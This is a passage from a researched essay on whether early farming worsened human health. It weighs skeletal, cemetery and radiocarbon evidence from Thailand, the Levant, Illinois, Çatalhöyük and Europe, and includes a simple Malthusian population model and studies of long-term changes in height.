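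Farm labour and other non-foraging work made up between 0% and 80% of outside work, depending on the camp. People had less leisure in the camps that foraged less. Across that range, the trend amounts to a loss of about 15 percentage points of daylight, or an hour and three-quarters in a 12-hour day. With only ten camps, the estimate is imprecise, and the true loss could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Women lost about 22 points, or more than two and a half hours, while men's leisure showed no clear change.

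Women did the extra work outside without doing fewer chores. Dyble and colleagues suggest that women can take on farm work more easily than hunting or fishing, which may need years of practice, or that men already had as little rest as they could manage. Adolescents in these camps worked outside for about 41% of daylight, as much as adult men did, which suggests that farmers were not the only people who depended on the labour of the young.

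The result fits the strong arms of Europe's farming women, but Agta farm work differs from early farming. Most Agta farmers work on other people's land, planting and harvesting irrigated rice that can yield three crops a year. Some of the non-foraging work is gathering rattan for sale. Selling labour and goods might lengthen the working day even without farming. Bhui and colleagues found this pattern among men but not women, so such selling does not easily explain why Agta women lost the most leisure.

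### What living foragers can stand for

Some people today live largely by foraging and still have hours to rest each day, which refutes the old belief that foraging always meant constant toil. When one people both forages and farms, as the Agta do, researchers can also see whose workday gets longer as farm work increases. This is better evidence about the effects of farming than a comparison between Kalahari foragers and medieval villagers.

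The Agta are a poor guide to the average working day before farming. They trade away about half of their meat and fish, mostly for rice and other farm products. Dyble and colleagues estimate that trading fish for rice gives them about three and a half times as many calories, and trading meat about two and a half times as many. Part of their leisure therefore depends on the work of neighbouring farmers. The observations also come from March to August, when calm rivers make fishing easy, and not from the typhoon season. Outsiders have changed Agta work in other ways too. *Limits to Indigenous Participation* describes men who disapprove of logging because it ruins their hunting grounds, but who often work for the loggers because they cannot keep them out.

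Foragers who lived before farming would have worked longer days than the Agta because they lacked such trade, but access to better land would have shortened their days. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

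## Places where health did not decline

Clark describes a worldwide decline in health. If health clearly did not decline in some places that adopted farming, then farming alone was not enough to damage it. But researchers need enough skeletons to detect a decline, and they have too few for several of the best-known exceptions.

### Rice farmers in Thailand

People lived at Ban Chiang, in north-eastern Thailand, from before the use of metal until the Iron Age. Partway through that time they acquired iron and water buffalo, probably because they were farming more intensively. In *Intensification of Agriculture at Ban Chiang* (2001), Pietrusewsky and Douglas compared earlier and later skeletons. They found that adults had not become shorter, and that tooth decay, infection, injuries and, in children, porous eye-socket lesions had not increased. They concluded that health had stayed much the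 same, probably because people kept eating a wide range of foods.

Some signs of health did worsen at Ban Chiang. Enamel defects and adult eye-socket lesions became more common, and average age at death fell. A rise in births can also lower the average age at death, but Pietrusewsky and Douglas found no sign of one, which makes it more likely that people were living shorter lives. Ban Chiang is therefore evidence against a general decline in health, but it doesn't rule out a more limited one.

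Ban Non Wat, in the same part of Thailand, has about 690 burials from between 1750 BC and AD 430. Its people grew rice from early on, but intensive wet-rice farming began in the region only in the Iron Age, after about 420 BC. In *Linear and appositional growth in infants and children from the prehistoric settlement*, Dhavale, Halcrow and colleagues (2017) measured the limb bones of 95 children and estimated their ages from their teeth. If children had grown less well in later periods, their bones would have been shorter at the same dental age, but the team found no difference between periods. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that few people had moved there from far away, so a change in ancestry is unlikely to have hidden a decline in growth.

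Of the 95 children, 71 lived in the Bronze Age, 16 in the Iron Age and only eight in the Neolithic, so only a drastic change in growth would have been noticeable. Dhavale and colleagues had predicted no significant difference, and with so few Neolithic and Iron Age children, they were likely to find none whether or not growth had changed.

They also describe a larger study by Siân Halcrow, who pooled 325 individuals from seven Thai sites and again found no change in children's growth over time. The Thai children's bones were shorter for their age than those of children from Wharram Percy, a medieval English village, but had thicker walls. Although their growth did not change, the Thai children may have been short of food or often ill throughout.

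The samples from the two previous sites include no foragers, so they cannot show what happened when foragers first took up crops. Two cemeteries in northern Vietnam, one of foragers and one of early farmers, allow a comparison for malaria. *Forager and farmer evolutionary adaptations to malaria* reports skeletal signs of thalassemia in both. Thalassemias are inherited blood disorders that give some protection against malaria, so they tend to become common where malaria kills many people. The foragers had thalassemia nearly 7,000 years ago, before farming reached the region, so clearing land for crops cannot have introduced malaria there, though the disease was a heavy burden on the early farmers too.

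### Before and after farming in the Levant

The Levant provides a more direct test because its last foragers, the Natufians, already built in stone and gathered wild grain. Comparing them with the farmers who followed comes closer to separating the effect of crops from the effect of settling down. *Paleopathology and the origin of agriculture in the Levant* (Eshed, Gopher and colleagues, 2010) reports on 200 Natufian skeletons and 205 Neolithic ones, the latest from about 5500 BC.

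Signs of disease in the bones below the skull were about as common in Natufians (10%) as in farmers (11.2%), according to figures from the paper that Dienekes (2010) quotes in *Changes in disease/trauma during the Neolithic transition in the Levant*. Arthritis rates also hardly changed. Inflammation of the bone, which usually indicates infection, rose from 1% to 4.4%, while head injuries fell from 16.7% of skulls to 2.9%.

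In the Levant, inflamed bones were more common among farmers than among Natufians and head injuries were less common, but both differences rest on few cases. Two Natufians and nine farmers had inflamed bones, while nine of 54 Natufian skulls and one of 34 Neolithic skulls had injuries. The reported P values, 0.033 for inflammation and 0.045 for head injuries, count only differences in one direction. Counting both directions raises them to about 0.06 and 0.08. This is some evidence of more infection and less violence among the farmers, but there is no sign that health collapsed.

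The evidence from teeth and ears is also mixed. Eshed, Gopher and Hershkovitz (2005), in *Tooth wear and dental pathology at the advent of agriculture*, found gum disease at a rate of 36.4% among Natufians and 19% among farmers. The farmers' teeth were also less worn, but had more tartar. A team at Tel Aviv University looked for traces of chronic ear infection in skulls from the last 15,000 years. According to Archaeology Magazine, the traces appeared in almost 70% of foragers, 55% of people in the early Neolithic, and 80% of people several thousand years later.

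Some of the later infections were serious. Hershkovitz (2015) reports DNA and cell-wall fats from tuberculosis bacteria in Levantine bones more than 8,000 years old, earlier than genetic estimates of when known strains originated.

### Maize in Illinois

The evidence for decline is much stronger in Illinois, where the increases in bone lesions at Dickson Mounds were too large for better survival to be a likely explanation. Dhavale and colleagues also cite several North American studies that used the same method that detected no change in Thailand. These studies found that the children of maize farmers had shorter limb bones for their age than the children of earlier people who foraged or combined foraging with crops.

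Adults may have died younger as well. In the master's thesis *Frailty in the Lower Illinois River Valley*, Schwalenberg (2020) examined 263 adults from six sites, three from before about AD 400 and three from the following five centuries. The earlier people already cultivated native seed crops, and the later ones added maize. The later adults died younger, but a smaller proportion had shin lesions, so counting only lesions would have made health appear to improve. Part of the fall in adult age at death could be due to population growth, so the children's stunted growth is better evidence of decline.

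The Illinois studies, like the Thai ones, mostly compare people who depended less on crops with people who depended on them more, so the two places are fairly comparable. Thai farmers intensified rice growing while still eating a varied diet, whereas maize came to dominate the diet at Dickson Mounds in Illinois.

### Twelve centuries at Çatalhöyük

Studying one community through time avoids some of the differences in climate, ancestry and custom that complicate comparisons between regions. Çatalhöyük, in south-central Turkey, is among the best places to do this, because people lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BC and buried many of their dead under the floors of their houses. *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) draws on 470 complete skeletons and partial remains of 272 other people.

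The settlement probably began as a few mud-brick houses. It grew quickly as birth rates rose and reached its greatest size and density in what Larsen and colleagues call the Middle period. It then shrank as births fell and people moved away. The houses stood so close together that people crossed their neighbours' roofs and climbed down ladders to get home. Animal pens, latrines and rubbish heaps lay nearby, and soil samples contained parasite eggs.

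If crowding drove ill health, signs of disease should have peaked in the Middle period. Most did not.

| | Early (7100–6700 BC) | Middle (6700–6500 BC) | Late (6500–5950 BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Small, growing | Largest, most crowded | Shrinking, dispersing |
| New bone on shins and other shafts | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Tooth decay, women | 10.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Tooth decay, men | 9.7% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

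New bone growth of the kind that infection often causes was most common in the Early period, when the community was small, and declined through the Middle and Late periods. Larsen and colleagues attribute the high Early figure to population growth and to pens and refuse near the houses, the Middle figure to density, and the low Late figure to dispersal. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could fit almost any sequence of numbers. The figures are consistent with crowding easing in the Late period, but not with infection rising and falling with the size of the community.

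The size of the community is disputed. Larsen and colleagues give a peak of 3,500 to 8,000 people, while *But some were more equal than others*, a later study of inequality at the site, cites recent estimates of between several hundred and perhaps a few thousand. A few hundred people in tightly packed houses could still have infected one another easily, but diseases that need a large population would have been less likely to persist. Larsen and colleagues found no tuberculosis or leprosy there.

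Diet and work changed on a different schedule. Cereals were the main food throughout, and most of the domestic meat came from sheep and goats, with cattle added later. Nitrogen in people's bones suggests that the share of animal protein rose and was highest in the Late period. A heavier form of nitrogen builds up along the food chain, so people who eat more animal food have more of it. Sheep bones and teeth indicate that flocks were grazing further away. People's thigh bones became stronger, particularly from front to back, as they do in people who walk long distances. The extra animal food seems to have required harder work and longer journeys from both adults and children, perhaps because they had used up the grazing and timber close to home.

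Almost everyone at Çatalhöyük had enamel defects on their permanent canines, so illness or hunger must have interrupted growth in nearly every childhood, though the interruptions may have been mild. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* compares the depth of such defects with the depth of a tooth's normal growth lines. By that measure, the Çatalhöyük defects were less severe than those of Upper Palaeolithic foragers or medieval people. Children grew much like well-nourished modern children, and their height for their age did not change while the settlement was occupied. However, children with enamel defects were smaller in the Late period than in the Middle period, so families may have become less able to protect a sick child.

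The evidence on violence fits the crowding argument most closely. Of 93 skulls, 25 had healed fractures, and 12 of these people had been hit more than once. The wounds match hard clay balls found at the site, which people could have thrown with slings. Injuries were most frequent in the Middle period. The overall rate of 27% is well above the rates for the Natufians and the Neolithic farmers of the southern Levant, although researchers may not have recorded injuries in the same way. Farming alone evidently did not determine the level of violence.

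Larsen and colleagues conclude that farming encouraged births and population growth while worsening living conditions. Their evidence supports the claim about births better than the claim about health. It also cannot show that the villagers were worse off than foragers, because Çatalhöyük had no foragers to compare them with.

In a commentary on these findings, *Early agriculture's toll on human health* (2019), Milner criticises the standard account of decline for using overly broad categories, assuming that health moved in one direction, and neglecting local context. The evidence from Çatalhöyük supports all three criticisms. A single score for "early farmers" there would combine falling infection, steady growth, heavier work and a wave of violence.

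### Farmers who relied on herds

Meat and milk from herding could make up for what cereals lack. Around the Baltic and in southern Scandinavia, crops from Southwest Asia grew poorly, and people relied on livestock and wild food for a long time. Stock and colleagues found that men in Scandinavia grew taller between about 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, and that both sexes did in the Baltic between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. Neither region shows the fall in height that people usually associate with farming.

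Herding may not explain why people in these places did not become shorter. Height in Scandinavia began to rise while people there were still foragers, and later migrants from the steppe probably brought genes for greater height. Stock and colleagues also cite research from southern Sweden that links greater height to the consolidation of combined farming and herding in the early Bronze Age, well after farming began. These cases show that people could take up farming without becoming shorter, but not how much milk or meat contributed.

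### What separates the cases

Crop choice probably affected tooth decay, since some starchy foods cause less of it than others, and this may be one reason why decay did not rise at Ban Chiang. Crop choice is a less convincing explanation for health in general. In South Asia, domestic rice appeared by about 9,000 years ago, yet men and women became shorter over the following millennia. Growing rice therefore did not guarantee stable height, although the decline cannot be attributed to rice because other crops spread there too.

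The foods people ate with the staple seem more important. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review of milk and growth, notes that people who eat more protein tend to be taller, and that animal protein is still associated with differences in height around the world. A varied diet also spreads risk. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* points out that foragers draw on several food sources that seldom all fail at once, whereas a farmer with one main crop can lose most of the year's food to a single drought or blight. Thailand's rich tropical environment and Çatalhöyük's flocks gave people alternatives that most maize farmers in Illinois may have lacked.

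Stock and colleagues favour the explanation that height held up better where farming developed slowly. Height was fairly stable after farming began in the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over millennia while they continued to forage. But the Nile Valley and South Asia do not fit this pattern. In the Nile Valley, crops and livestock arrived from the Levant as a nearly complete package, yet height shows no long-term trend. In South Asia, height fell even though people came to depend on farming only after about 4,000 years ago. Slow change may have helped mainly because people kept eating wild food during the transition.

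The evidence that population density increased infection is stronger than the evidence that it caused poor growth. Some researchers find more infectious disease in Iron Age Southeast Asia, when populations became denser and traded more widely, but no measurable change in children's growth. The late rise in ear infections in the Levant is also consistent with density increasing infection. The fall in bone lesions at Çatalhöyük is harder to explain by density, and where people kept animals and dumped waste may have mattered more there than the number of people.

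Climate could explain some of these patterns. North-eastern Thailand became drier from about 1500 BC, and drought may have forced the herders of Çatalhöyük to travel farther. Researchers can rarely separate the effects of a bad crop from those of bad weather when both lasted for centuries.

Small samples make the exceptions less certain than they appear, but they cannot explain all of them. The Levantine studies include hundreds of skeletons and about 2,000 teeth, enough that a decline as large as the one at Dickson Mounds would probably have been detected. Health was most likely to decline where people came to rely on one staple and ate little animal food, and infection was most likely to rise where they also lived close together among waste. Many early farmers still hunted, fished and gathered, so the worst effects would often have fallen on descendants who had fewer other foods.

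## How farming raised births and why people absorbed the extra food

Population grew with farming even where health got worse. The main reason seems to be that women had more children. Birth rates rose when farming began and death rates rose later, a sequence demographers call the Neolithic Demographic Transition. Cemeteries provide fairly good evidence for the rise in births. Researchers mostly infer the rise in deaths, because without it the population would have reached impossible numbers.

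### Counting the young in a cemetery

The juvenility index is the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 divided by the number aged 5 and over. It leaves out younger children, whose remains are often missing.

Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, calculated the index for 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere. Farming reached these places thousands of years apart, so he dated each cemetery relative to the local start of farming. The index rose from about 20% when farming began to about 30% a thousand years later.

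Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found much the same in 101 European cemeteries. The median index was 16% among Mesolithic foragers and 27% among Neolithic farmers, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance (P = 0.006). The index rose for about 720 years after farming arrived and then levelled off.

Bocquet-Appel found a smaller difference in a simpler comparison, which grouped nearly 20,000 skeletons from 138 cemeteries by how much people moved around. The index was 22.3% for mobile foragers, 22.9% for partly settled foragers who ate a lot of shellfish, and 25.4% for farmers. The farmers' average includes cemeteries from early in the transition, which is probably one reason it is well below 30%. The partly settled foragers came from only eight cemeteries, too few to distinguish them clearly from either of the other groups.

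### Why a young cemetery can mean many births

As Wood and colleagues warned, population growth alone can raise the share of young people in a cemetery. Suppose that of every 100 people who reach the age of five, 20 die at about 12 and the other 80 at about 50. If the population is steady, the index is 20%.

Now suppose that the population grows by 1.2% a year while everyone's chances of survival stay the same. The people who die at 50 this year were born 38 years before the children who die at 12, when there were only about 64% as many births. For every 20 young people, the cemetery therefore receives about 51 older ones instead of 80:

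index = 20 / (20 + 51) ≈ 28%

Shorter lives can raise the index too. In a steady population, it equals the share of five-year-olds who die before they turn 20, so a rise to 30% could mean that more of them were dying young. But a population that loses more of its young will shrink unless women have more babies or infants or adults survive better. If survival did not improve in either group, a higher index in a population that was not shrinking means more births. The index is much weaker evidence about whether childhood had become more dangerous.

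Bocquet-Appel used preindustrial model populations to estimate the increase in births. In these populations, the index predicts about 96% of the variation in birth rates. He estimates that annual births rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people, although one of his tables gives 56. The total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would bear over a full reproductive life, rose from 5.2 to 7.2 in that table, but to 6.8 in his text. *When the world's population took off* gives the increase as two births per woman. Bocquet-Appel treats such figures as orders of magnitude.

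### A check against radiocarbon dates

More people leave behind more hearths, bones and charred seeds, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough guide to its population. Downey and colleagues collected 8,023 dates from 24 regions of central and north-western Europe. Archaeologists date famous monuments repeatedly, so the team grouped the dates into 4,090 phases of occupation and weighted each phase equally. To account for settlement size, they also assumed that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a forager one.

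On this evidence, forager populations grew slowly before farming arrived. Farming populations then grew steeply, but within centuries they collapsed in many regions. The cemeteries also show a dip about 2,000 years after farming began, though there are so few skeletons that it could be chance.

Downey and colleagues report a significant correlation between the radiocarbon curve and the juvenility index. This is limited evidence, because they smoothed both curves, and smooth curves that each rise and fall once will often correlate. The index also reflects how fast a population is growing, while the radiocarbon curve reflects how large it is, so the two should not peak at the same time. The fact that both rose soon after farming arrived is stronger evidence, because they are prone to different errors. For example, unusual burial customs would distort the index without affecting radiocarbon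 dates from hearths. Genetic studies cited by Parkinson and colleagues also support a rise, estimating that population growth increased fivefold after people adopted farming in Europe, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

### Why deaths must have risen

Suppose that women have five children each, two of whom survive to become parents, so that the population only replaces itself. If women start having seven children and the same proportion survive, 2.8 become parents instead of two. Each generation is then 1.4 times as large as the last. With 28 years between generations, this is growth of about 1.2% a year, and over a thousand years it comes to:

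1.4^(1000/28) ≈ 160,000

A group of 1,000 people would have 160 million descendants, but real populations grew far more slowly. Wprost's *Trudno w to uwierzyć, ale ludzkość na rolnictwie straciła. Mogło być lepiej* reports estimates that Europe had about 1,500 people around 33,000 BC and 8.2 million by 2000 BC, an average growth rate of less than 0.03% a year. Bocquet-Appel thinks early farming populations grew by 0.1% to 0.2% a year. At 0.2%, a population doubles in about 350 years and becomes roughly seven times as large in a thousand.

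Population grew so slowly that if women had seven children each, only about 30% of those children can have survived to the usual age of parenthood, down from 40% when women had five. On average, a mother of seven would have lost nearly five children before that age, compared with three for a mother of five.

Bocquet-Appel estimates that life expectancy at birth fell from about 25 years to 18. By the end of the transition, half the population would have been 17 or younger. Despite the extra births, average family size would have risen only from 4.3 people to 4.7. He derived these figures by assuming that the population hardly grew. The cemeteries do not directly show the rise in mortality.

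The arithmetic also does not show when the extra deaths came. At 1.2% a year, a population grows about elevenfold in 200 years, which is large but not absurd for a few villages surrounded by good land. Several generations of early farmers could have had more children without losing a larger share of them. This would fit Diamond's view that farmers had plenty at first.

The extra deaths might also have come mainly in disasters. Children may have been in more danger than forager children even in ordinary years, or they may have been just as safe until a famine, an epidemic or a war killed much of the community. Either pattern could produce long-term growth of 0.2% a year, though childhood would have been very different. The collapses that Downey and colleagues found suggest that disasters account for at least some of the deaths.

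### Child deaths among foragers

Foragers lost many children too. In the forager groups that demographers have studied closely, roughly 40% to 50% of children died before 15. Even that death rate is too low to keep a population steady if women have five children each. If half the children lived to become parents, the population would grow by about 0.8% a year, or nearly 3,000-fold in a thousand years.

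Foragers in the distant past cannot have sustained that growth either. They must have lost more children than recent foragers do, had fewer births, or suffered occasional disasters that cancelled out growth. In *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, Jonathan Wells and Jay Stock describe population growth before farming as very slow overall, with local booms and busts. The level of child mortality before farming is also inferred, so it is hard to say how much it increased with farming.

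Births and child deaths can rise together. Among the present-day Agta, women in more settled camps had more births and lost more children than women in mobile camps, but still ended up with more surviving children. If early farming had the same effect, it would explain how a population could grow while its children faced a greater risk of dying.

But settling down does not always have this effect. Harpending pointed out that settled Ju/'hoansi children were more likely to survive than others. Modern settlements may provide medicine or bought food that no Neolithic village had, so neither people is a close match for the first farmers.

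Bocquet-Appel suggests that dirty water, human waste, diseases from animals and less breastfeeding killed more young children in farming villages. His list of possible diseases includes measles, which was almost certainly too recent to affect early farmers, and he acknowledges that the role of infection is mainly hypothetical. In the cemeteries he studied, the share of skeletons aged under five rose and fell with the juvenility index. This fits either a higher infant death rate or a higher birth rate, since more babies at the same risk of death leave more infant graves.

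### Shorter gaps between births

Over 24 years of childbearing, a woman who gives birth about every five years has five children, and one who gives birth about every three and a half years has seven. Having two more children therefore required a smaller change in birth spacing than the one Diamond described, from four years to two.

Studies have produced contradictory results on Diamond's explanation, that forager mothers had to carry their toddlers. Another explanation is that farming provided foods for weaning. Frequent suckling helps delay the return of a woman's menstrual cycle, and soft porridge and later animal milk would have let mothers nurse less or stop sooner. But several studies have found no link between how intensely babies suckled and when their mothers' cycles returned.

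Bocquet-Appel prefers an explanation based on energy balance, the energy a mother gets from food minus what she spends on making milk and on physical activity. He draws on research by Claudia Valeggia and Peter Ellison, who found that breastfeeding women began to menstruate again after their energy balance had been positive for about three or four months. He describes the delay before another pregnancy can begin as:

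delay = *t* + *e* + *c*

Here *t* is the time until the mother's energy balance turns positive, *e* is how long it must stay positive before her cycle returns, and *c* is any further period in which custom forbids sex after a birth. A settled woman spends less energy walking with a child, and cereals and pulses give her a reliable supply of calories, both of which shorten *t*. Settled foragers with energy-rich food, such as the Natufians, would also have had a shorter *t*, so births could have started to rise before anyone farmed.

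Customs about sex after childbirth seem to have worked against higher birth rates among farmers. In a sample of 201 societies, 45% of settled farming peoples expected couples to abstain from sex for at least a year after a birth, compared with 25% of mobile foragers. If farming women nevertheless had more children, other parts of the delay between births must have shortened enough to make up for the longer abstinence.

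The best evidence for the effect of settling down comes from the Nunamiut of northern Alaska, who settled between about 1950 and 1965. Their birth rate rose sharply within a generation, and it tended to be higher in years when they imported more cereals. Their diet, work and contact with outsiders all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. In the Levant, the juvenility index rose in two periods when gazelle bones became rarer in rubbish. This fits a shift from game to plant foods, though people also settled down as they hunted less.

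Bocquet-Appel's largest test is less convincing. He compared 172 Native American societies in western North America and found that people lived more densely where they moved less. Among those who farmed, population was also denser where crops made up more of the diet. But he had no birth figures, so he used population density instead. Crops can feed more people per square mile whether or not women have babies closer together, so we would expect his result even if energy balance had no effect on fertility.

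If the energy explanation is right, a long rise in births is hard to reconcile with constant hunger among early farmers from the start, because women who were chronically short of calories should have had longer gaps between births. Women could still have lacked protein, iron or vitamins while getting enough energy from grain. Early weaning could also have raised both births and deaths, because it brings forward the next pregnancy and exposes the baby to contaminated food and water.

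### Energy moved from growth to reproduction

Wells and Stock offer a biological reason why a larger food supply could go with smaller bodies. They divide the body's energy use among four functions: maintenance (repairing tissues), growth, reproduction, and defence, mainly against infection. Energy used for one function is not available for the others. They propose that farming increased the energy supply but also brought more infection. Under these conditions, they argue, people whose bodies put more energy into immunity and childbearing left more descendants, even if they grew less and their tissues were in worse repair.

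Experiments with guppies in Trinidad's mountain streams illustrate the principle. Guppies below the waterfalls live among predators and breed early. When researchers moved some of these fish above the waterfalls, where they were safer, their descendants bred later and had fewer but larger young. Some of the difference was genetic. Wells and Stock think that many of the changes in humans happened too fast to be mainly genetic and that bodies adjusted to their conditions as they grew.

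Their account also suggests a biological cause for the osteological paradox, because a stronger immune response can keep people alive through infections but leave them in worse condition.

The theory can fit almost any result. If farmers grew taller, it could be because they had energy to spare, and if they grew shorter, it could be because they had diverted energy to reproduction or defence. To be testable, the theory has to predict where and when bodies should shrink. If births took energy away from growth, bodies should have shrunk most where and when the population grew fastest.

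Parkinson and colleagues used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to trace population in the central Mediterranean. They found that it grew rapidly from about 8,100 years ago, when farming arrived, to a peak about 7,500 years ago. Height and body weight were lowest about 6,500 years ago, after population had been falling for a millennium. Average height had been falling gradually since the ice age, and the decline steepened about 900 years before the first farmers arrived. Farming therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have kept people small.

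Parkinson has since tested the idea across Europe in *Fifteen thousand years of bioarchaeological data reveal life history trade-offs among Europe's first farmers* (2026). According to takoekino.pro's *Ранние европейские земледельцы заплатили за бум рождаемости низкорослостью и худобой*, the study combined 60,197 radiocarbon dates with body measurements from 3,007 skeletons, estimates of bone strength for 2,150 people, and chemical traces of diet from nearly 31,000. About 8,500 years ago, the number of radiocarbon dates rose sharply while height and estimated weight fell. In northern Europe, population grew more slowly and height fell less than in the south.

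The contrast between north and south matches the theory's prediction, but the two regions also differed in other ways. Northerners ate more meat and dairy, and Parkinson suggests that the extra protein protected their growth. The turning point 8,500 years ago also coincides with the arrival of farmers from Anatolia, whose ancestry may explain some of the change in body size. Farming reached north-western Europe only about 6,000 years ago, so that turning point mainly applies to the south and south-east.

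News reports disagree about the size of the change. Takoekino.pro writes that the study confirmed earlier findings that farmers were about 4 cm shorter than foragers, while Wprost attributes a 3.8 cm difference to earlier research alone. The 3.8 cm figure matches the result of Marciniak and colleagues, so it should not be counted as an independent measurement.

Uzoigwe (2026), replying to Parkinson in *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, proposed instead that a shortage of vitamin D might have made early farmers smaller until lighter skin became common. Such a shortage can stunt growth and weaken bone. Foragers got vitamin D from their food, but farmers got much less from theirs, and Europe's winter sun is too weak for skin, especially dark skin, to make enough.

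Uzoigwe's letter contains no new data. A shortage of sunlight should have harmed northerners most, but southerners lost more height. Uzoigwe suggests that natural selection in the sunnier south favoured small bodies, which have more skin for their volume, while the cold favoured larger bodies in the north. That is possible, but it replaces a simple explanation based on deficiency with a more complicated one based on selection. Uzoigwe notes that researchers could test the idea by comparing Parkinson's measurements with the strength of sunlight at each latitude.

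### A small Malthusian model

Births and biology explain how a population could grow, and Malthusian dynamics explain why that growth used up the extra food. In this process, which Thomas Malthus described at the end of the eighteenth century, extra food raises births or survival until food per person falls back.

Imagine a valley that yields 1,000 rations of food however many people live there. Births rise and deaths fall when people eat better:

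births per 1,000 people = 30 + 10 × rations per person

deaths per 1,000 people = 50 − 10 × rations per person

Births and deaths are equal when each person has one ration, so the valley settles at 1,000 people, with 40 births and 40 deaths a year. That population is the valley's carrying capacity, the number of people an area can feed with a given way of getting food.

Farming then doubles the harvest to 2,000 rations. At first everyone has two rations, births rise to 50, deaths fall to 30, and the population grows by 2% a year. After a century there are about 1,865 people with 1.07 rations each. Growth stops at 2,000 people, when each person has one ration, the same as a forager had.

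In this version, welfare returns to its old level, so farming must change something besides the size of the harvest to leave people worse off. The table shows the conditions the valley settles into if farming also adds ten births per 1,000 people at any given ration, or ten deaths, or both. In a steady population, life expectancy is 1,000 divided by the death rate.

| Change | Rations per person | People | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Life expectancy |
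|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (foraging) | 1.0 | 1,000 | 40 | 25 years |
| Harvest doubles | 1.0 | 2,000 | 40 | 25 years |
| Harvest doubles, more births | 0.5 | 4,000 | 45 | 22 years |
| Harvest doubles, more deaths | 1.5 | 1,333 | 45 | 22 years |
| Harvest doubles, more of both | 1.0 | 2,000 | 50 | 20 years |

If settled life makes it easier to have children, the population keeps growing after food per person has fallen to its old level, and stops only when hunger has raised deaths to match births. If village life brings more disease, it keeps the population smaller, so people eat better but die younger. When both happen, people eat as much as foragers did but live five years less on average.

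The evidence from early farmers looks most like the combined case. That case would explain why infection increased in some places without much change in children's growth, as seems to have happened in Iron Age Thailand. It would also mean that farming could have harmed people even where average height stayed steady. The numbers in the table are made up, though, and a different balance between extra births and extra disease would leave people hungrier or better fed than before.

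People could also end up worse off in ways the model leaves out. A ration of grain may have as many calories as a ration of game and nuts but less protein. People may also have to work longer hours for it, or a ruler may take part of it.

However, population growth cancels out only those improvements that raise births or survival. A more comfortable house or a better song could make life permanently better, because neither increases the population. Steady progress also helps a little. If the valley's harvest grew by 0.1% to 0.2% every year, the population would never quite catch up, and people would each have 5% to 10% more food than at the old level.

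Real farmers also produce more food when there are more of them, because they can clear and weed more land. This slows the decline in food per person but does not prevent it if each additional worker adds less food than the one before. Moving to new land can postpone the decline as long as there is land to take.

### Seven thousand years of height in Europe and Asia

Jörg Baten and Manon Stephan, economic historians at the University of Tübingen, looked for this pattern across two continents with the archaeologist Mark Hudson and others. According to AGI's *Perché per millenni il progresso non ci ha reso più alti* (2026), they estimated height from 18,457 skeletons, mostly of ordinary people. The skeletons came from 783 sites in 45 countries and dated from 5000 BC to AD 1900.

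According to Naked Science's *Рост людей показал, что технологический прогресс не всегда улучшал жизнь*, the researchers compared height with two historical databases, one with estimates of past population density and the other with records of past societies' technology and institutions. As Malthus would have predicted, societies with more advanced technology were more densely populated, but AGI reports that their people were not taller before the modern era.

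This evidence does not prove the point, because the population figures for early periods are reconstructions rather than counts, and because technology and density both tended to increase over time. The researchers do not claim that new technology made people shorter.

An earlier discussion paper by many of the same researchers contains a sharper test. In *The Great Divergence and Convergence of Stature in Eurasia*, Baten, Stephan and colleagues found that people were shorter where population was denser, and that height often increased after epidemics. An epidemic kills people but leaves the fields and tools, so if food per person matters, the survivors' children should grow taller. But epidemics may also kill frail, short people more often than others, which would raise average height without improving anyone's diet.

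Baten's main example is eleventh-century China, where farmers began growing higher-yielding rice. In Infobae's *La estatura, el reflejo de la salud y la nutrición* (2026), he says people had more children as security for old age, so each person ended up with less food and less high-quality protein. That is a fall below the old level, which could happen in the valley only if people had more children at any given ration or the food itself got worse, and Baten describes both.

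In the study, men in South and Southeast Asia averaged 178 cm about 7,000 years ago and little more than 160 cm in the nineteenth century. AGI and Naked Science both give that location, while Infobae names only Southeast Asia. Gazzetta.gr's *Μελέτησαν 18.457 αρχαία οστά και ανακάλυψαν τι έκανε τους ανθρώπους ψηλότερους* places the men in China, which is almost certainly a mistake. AGI reports that the height of Chinese men fell by 0.54 cm per thousand years, which adds up to less than 4 cm over the whole period, not 18.

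An 18 cm decline in height is also too large to attribute to food alone without knowing more about ancestry. Farmers from further north moved into Southeast Asia during this period and mixed with local foragers, so the short men of the nineteenth century descended only partly from the taller men of 7,000 years ago.

Chinese women became about 1.51 cm shorter per thousand years, nearly three times the decline among Chinese men. A general food shortage does not by itself explain this difference. Families may have fed sons better than daughters, as some seem to have done in the first farming villages of northern central Europe. In the discussion paper, Baten and colleagues also found that people, especially women, were taller in societies with stronger legal systems, while institutions that served elites were associated mainly with taller men.

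The study provides little evidence about the first farmers because it begins in 5000 BC, when people in Southwest Asia had already been farming for about 4,000 years. Men in Southwest and Central Asia became moderately taller over the following millennia. In northern Europe, height rose from a low point about 5,000 years ago, when men averaged 162 cm, and began to fall again only between AD 500 and 1000. The long decline in height in much of Asia is better evidence of how crowded farming societies affected people later than of how farming affected the people who first adopted it.

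## Why people took up farming

The first people to plant grain could not have foreseen what farming would do to their descendants thousands of years later, so they needed some other reason to clear ground and wait months for a harvest. The best-known attempt to compare farming with foraging suggests that farming took more work to feed a family, so saving labor may not have been the reason.

### What an hour of farm work produced

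In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles compared how much food farmers and foragers get from an hour's work. No one can measure how long the first farmers worked, so he used 15 estimates for later farmers who worked with hand tools, mostly where land was plentiful, and five estimates for foragers.

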